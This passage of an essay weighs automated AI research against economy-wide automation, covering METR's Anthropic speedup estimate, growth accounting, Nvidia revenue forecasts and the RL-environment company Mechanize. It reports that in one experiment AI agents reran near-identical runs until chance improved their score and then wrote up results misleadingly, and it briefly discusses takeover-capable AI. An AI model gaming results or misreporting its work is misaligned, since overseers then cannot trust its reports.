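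Claude rated its own role, so the 26% needs outside confirmation. The figure also measures who does the work, which may be a poor guide to how fast the work gets done. Handing a quarter of the tasks to Claude may save little time if the remaining tasks are the slow ones.

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) summarised the findings and their limits in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4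 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, the kind Erdil discounts. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

AI did worst in an attempt to test a whole research project. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that neither model had seen. The paper's technique lets a model teach itself from its own mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the paper's gains, adjusted for how much its method slowed training, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved none. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and wrote up the results misleadingly.

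Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training also fell short, so a lack of ideas was not the only problem. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the paper's method and gave up after several experiments went badly. This looks like the weakness in judgement that Erdil and Besiroglu described. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reached a similar conclusion from two case studies, though it noted that agents make progress where success is easy to verify.

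Still, Owen and Bye tested only one innovation. They also set a high standard by comparing the agents with a paper that had succeeded, since many human attempts at a new technique fail. The companies have since released stronger models.

### What partial automation is worth

Erdil and Barnett pointed out in Epoch AI's essay that software libraries and coding assistants had already automated parts of research with only marginal benefits. METR's estimate suggests that this is no longer true at Anthropic. The speed-up also came before AI took over ordinary office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models real tasks from their own organisation, and the best model scored 65% on average. The claim that AI research will be automated late was therefore wrong about partial automation, but it may still be right about full automation, which no company has achieved.

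A software-only takeoff depends heavily on how much of the work people still do. If AI did a share s of researchers' work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research effort could rise at most 1/(1−s) times, or tenfold if s were 90%. On a fixed stock of chips, Erdil's tenfold acceleration would require a hundredfold rise in research effort, even if effort and compute had equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 1. People could then do no more than 1% of the work. Owen and Bye had to check every result their agents reported, so people's share in such projects was still well above 1% in the autumn of 2026.

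## Why they expect growth from economy-wide automation, and why they founded Mechanize

Erdil and Besiroglu also expect a feedback loop, but they expect it to run through the whole economy. Companies pay for AI that does some of their ordinary work. AI developers spend the money on more chips and larger models, and wider use gives them data from real workplaces. Better models then take over more work. Eventually AI helps make the chips and supply the many industries that chipmaking depends on.

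Besiroglu told Patel that calling rapid AI progress an "intelligence explosion", the usual term, was "kind of like calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion". Power increased enormously, but farming, transport, law and finance also changed, and people moved to cities. He expects very smart AI systems to be one change among many in the same way. The comparison works as a description of a whole economy changing, but steam engines did not design better steam engines, as AI systems would design better AI systems in the software loop.

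### How automation could speed up growth

A standard formula for an economy's output is

Y = A · K^0.4 · L^0.6

where K is capital (machines and buildings), L is labour and A is productivity. The exponent of 0.6 is the figure that Epoch AI gave for the United States, and it means that 1% more labour yields about 0.6% more output.

Investment today can add machines but not people. Ten per cent more machines raise output by less than 4%, so growth from investment alone fades. If AI could do every job, investment could add workers too. Increasing both machines and AI workers by 10% would raise output by 10%, enough to fund the next 10% increase. A larger economy also provides more experience to learn from, which raises productivity (A), so growth would accelerate. Erdil and Barnett thought growth might reach ten times today's rate or more.

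Automating all remote work might not be enough for explosive growth without capable robots. By Erdil's figures, jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages. If AI could do only those jobs, then by the same formula 10% more machines and AI workers would raise output by about 6.7%, and growth from investment would still fade unless productivity rose quickly enough to make up for it.

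Erdil and Barnett expected the path to transformative AI to be gradual, "diffuse and salient." They thought AI would spread through many industries, and would displace workers on a large scale before it greatly accelerated science or the economy. They expected public opinion to change profoundly in those years, and warned policymakers not to assume it would stay the same until transformative AI arrives.

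### How much growth comes from research

The case for expecting more growth from automating ordinary work than from automating research and development (R&D) rests partly on growth accounting, which divides past growth among its sources. US labour productivity has grown by about 1.9% a year since 1988. About half of this came from capital deepening, meaning more capital per worker. Another 0.8 percentage points came from total factor productivity, the growth that extra inputs do not explain. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes 0.2 of those points to private R&D. Erdil and Barnett added about as much for public R&D, using a 2023 estimate by Fieldhouse and Mertens, which brings the total for R&D to 0.4 points, or roughly 20% of productivity growth.

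They attributed much of the rest to better management, learning by doing and the spread of existing knowledge. They also estimated that 1% more labour raises output about five times as much as 1% more R&D. They put the country's spending on labour in general at about 20 times its spending on research labour, which makes ordinary work the larger market.

But these last two figures also imply that an extra dollar raises output more when spent on research. Increasing labour by 1% costs about 20 times as much as increasing research labour by 1%, but yields only about five times the benefit. Even after allowing for researchers' equipment, extra spending on R&D would raise output perhaps two to four times as much as the same spending on ordinary labour. Erdil and Barnett argued that companies would still deploy most AI outside research because most of the benefit of research goes to other people.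 That is true of much R&D, but less so of AI research, because a lab can keep a better training method secret and use it immediately.

Another objection is that growth accounting counts investment separately from invention, although companies often buy machines because an invention has made them worth buying. In the standard long-run model, each point of productivity growth eventually leads to enough extra investment to raise output per worker by 1/0.6, or about 1.7 points. This raises R&D's contribution from 0.4 points to about 0.67, or 35% of the total, which weakens the argument but doesn't reverse it.

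Erdil and Barnett considered the related objection that the data understate R&D's contribution because its benefits spill over widely. They answered that productivity varies across countries and periods for too many reasons other than R&D. Even if R&D caused all productivity growth, as Bloom and colleagues assumed in 2020, the resulting estimates imply that 1% more R&D spending raises output by only about 0.3%, half the effect of 1% more labour. This defends their claim about total value well, but it makes the return on each extra dollar of research look even higher.

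### Economic value and danger are separate questions

Growth accounting cannot show whether AI will become dangerous inside a lab before it transforms the economy. Greenblatt has raised this question about takeover-capable AI, meaning AI that could seize control from people if it tried. Such a system might have brought in very little revenue by the time it became dangerous, because a lab could use its chips for its own research and sell almost none of the resulting ability. National statistics would then barely reflect it.

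The founders expect broad automation first because they think an AI able to replace researchers could do most other jobs too. But customers need time to buy the systems and reorganise their work. If AI went from doing some office tasks to replacing researchers within a year or two, a lab could have a fully automated research staff while most offices had changed little. Broad automation comes first only if progress is slow enough for other businesses to adopt AI as it improves, and the two sides disagree about how fast progress will be.

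Some forecasters now think research could be automated quite early. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a probability of a bit below 30% that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028, up from around 15% previously. The post calls such guesses unstable. By comparison, in April 2025 Erdil gave a 30% probability that remote work would be fully automated within ten years.

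### The revenue forecast

Erdil doubted that he could use any measure of how impressive AI seems to predict when it would replace workers, so he used revenue instead. He chose Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, because it reports its revenue every quarter and sells to most large buyers. He then estimated how much revenue would correspond to full automation of remote work. Wages are about 60% of US output, and 46% of wages go to jobs that people can do from home, so those jobs pay about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the world figure would be about $30 trillion. He lowered it to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs.

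If Nvidia's revenue grew exponentially, it would reach $20 trillion in seven to eight years. But since early 2023 its annualized revenue had grown nearly linearly, by about $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace it would take centuries to reach $20 trillion. Erdil thought a path between these two was most plausible, with the growth rate falling by around 30% each time revenue doubled. This fitted his median of about 20 years. He cited the internet industry as a precedent. Its revenue doubled about ten times in the 1990s but, after inflation, at most twice more between 2000 and 2025.

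Nvidia's later results allow a first check. Its revenue was $39.3 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025, an annual rate of $157 billion. Reaching $20 trillion would take seven more doublings. If growth slows by 30% per doubling, each doubling takes about 43% longer than the last. The table starts all the paths from that quarter and includes two versions of the slowing path, because the date revenue reaches $20 trillion depends heavily on the initial growth rate.

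| Path | Time to reach $20 trillion a year | Annual rate in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling every 12 to 14 months | 7 to 8 years | $450–530 billion |
| Slowing, first doubling in about 9 months | 20 years | $590 billion |
| Slowing, first doubling in 12 months | 26 years | $470 billion |
| Linear, $20 billion added each quarter | about 250 years | $300 billion |

In November 2026 Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That is an annual rate of $463 billion, far above the linear path, which Erdil considered too pessimistic. We can't yet tell from this figure whether revenue is following the exponential path or the slowing one, because the two are still almost level if the first doubling takes a year. By early 2029 the exponential path would be at about $2 trillion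 a year and the slowing path at about $1.1 trillion, which should be easy to tell apart.

So far, growth in Nvidia's sales has sped up, averaging about 85% a year over the 21 months and 103% over the last twelve. This is only mild evidence against the slowdown Erdil predicted, because internet revenue also grew very fast until the crash, and because Nvidia's sales measure what companies spend on AI chips, which can exceed what AI earns for them.

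Erdil's second reason for a date about 20 years away was that AI would at first need at least as much computing power as the brains of the workers it replaced. If chip prices keep falling at the present rate, $10 trillion a year would by then buy about ten times his estimate of the computing power of all human brains.

When Patel asked when AI would be able to do literally everything a remote worker does, Erdil said around 2045. Besiroglu suggested shortening Erdil's forecast by five years, or 20%. He also said it would change his mind "quite a lot" if OpenAI reached something like $500 billion in revenue. He thought $100 billion was fairly likely anyway. These estimates date from April 2025, before the results in mathematics and the measured speed-up at Anthropic.

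### What Mechanize sells

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) announced Mechanize on 17 April 2025. They expected most of AI's value to come from automating ordinary labour "rather than from 'geniuses in a data center'", a phrase used by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They put the world's wages at around $60 trillion a year, including $18 trillion in the United States. AI could not yet capture much of this, they wrote, because models were unreliable and could not stick to long plans. Mechanize would build simulated workplaces where models could learn to do better.

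Mechanize sells reinforcement learning (RL) environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic grading, to the leading AI labs. It does not train models itself. In one of these environments, a model might have to add a feature to an application or find a bug in an unfamiliar code base, and its grade becomes the reward used in training.

According to Mechanize's page for job applicants, one engineer thinks of a task, usually by looking for something the best models do badly, and writes a grader that combines ordinary software tests with a second AI model that follows a marking guide. Most of the effort goes into making the grader fair. In an example of a bad task, the instructions were ambiguous, so a model saved its work to its own copy of a project and received a zero. In an example of a good task, the model fails because it makes an important design decision without consulting the people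 it works for. A typical task takes about a week to make. The company had around 35 staff.

Software was a natural place to start, even though the founders expect AI to replace software engineers later than most office workers. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil proposed "replication training", in which a model reproduces an existing program from a detailed specification. The internet has plenty of programs to copy, and a grader can check whether the copy behaves like the original. Mechanize's GBA Eval of May 2026 is similar. The test gives a coding agent 24 hours to write an emulator for the Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console, from scratch, according to ifeng's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026).

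The founders estimated that reinforcement learning on the scale of the largest pre-training runs would need tasks that take people about 10,000 years in total. Mechanize couldn't build that many by hand. If each of its 35 staff built one task a week, and each task took a person a month to complete, the company would produce tasks worth at most about 150 years of work each year. The founders also doubted that replication training would lead to full automation of labour, since a model that can build software to a precise specification may still be poor at management and open-ended planning.

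Mechanize raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million in spring 2026. In August SiliconANGLE reported in *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) that Google was in talks to pay around $1.5 billion for a non-exclusive licence and to hire some of the staff. Sina reported in *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) that the deal went through, although the final price is unclear. Besiroglu has worked at Google DeepMind since August, and more than ten Mechanize engineers reportedly moved there too. Mechanize continues under a new chief executive.

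This is a commercial success, but it only weakly supports the bet on ordinary labour. Google wanted help with coding, where its models had fallen behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Google's interest shows that training data for software engineering is valuable, which people who believe in a software-only takeoff would also expect.

Mechanize's founders had a financial interest in the view that AI's value lies in ordinary work and that labs need more data to capture that value. Patel, who interviewed them, disclosed that he had invested in the company, but neither his interest nor theirs refutes the arguments. Erdil and Besiroglu published their estimates of returns to research effort in 2024, before Mechanize existed, and Patel spent much of the interview arguing against the founders.

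### Whether Mechanize feeds the loop its founders doubt

AI research is largely software work, so a company that makes models better at software engineering may bring automated AI research closer. Mechanize also supplies data, which Erdil counted among the bottlenecks. As long as engineers must spend a week on each task, data is scarce, which supports his argument. But Mechanize has told applicants that AI already does some of the work of creating tasks, and that this share will grow. If models learn to write and check good environments for themselves, that bottleneck will become much smaller.

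Barnett has defended the company by arguing that the software loop is unlikely, so better coding models will mostly lead to the gradual automation he expects. He also argues that faster AI is good on balance even if he is wrong about the loop. In the founding announcement, the founders similarly promise "vast abundance" and much higher living standards, which they want to bring about as soon as possible.

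The first defence depends on how confident the founders are. Erdil gives a software-only takeoff a 10% chance, and even that is a reason for caution if such a takeoff could be disastrous. But Mechanize is only one small supplier, so its responsibility is limited. The labs were already working hard on coding, and other companies could sell them similar environments, so Mechanize may have brought automated research forward only slightly. That would reduce the harm and the benefit Barnett hopes for by the same amount.

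The second defence will not persuade critics such as Mowshowitz, or Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, because they fear that advanced AI could kill everyone. If they are right, a disaster would prevent the abundance permanently, whereas a delay would postpone it by some years. Barnett's side can answer that people who would have benefited from faster growth and better medicine will die during the delay. Whether delay would do more good than harm depends on the probability of disaster and on whether extra years would reduce it, and the founders do not estimate either in their work on growth and software efficiency.
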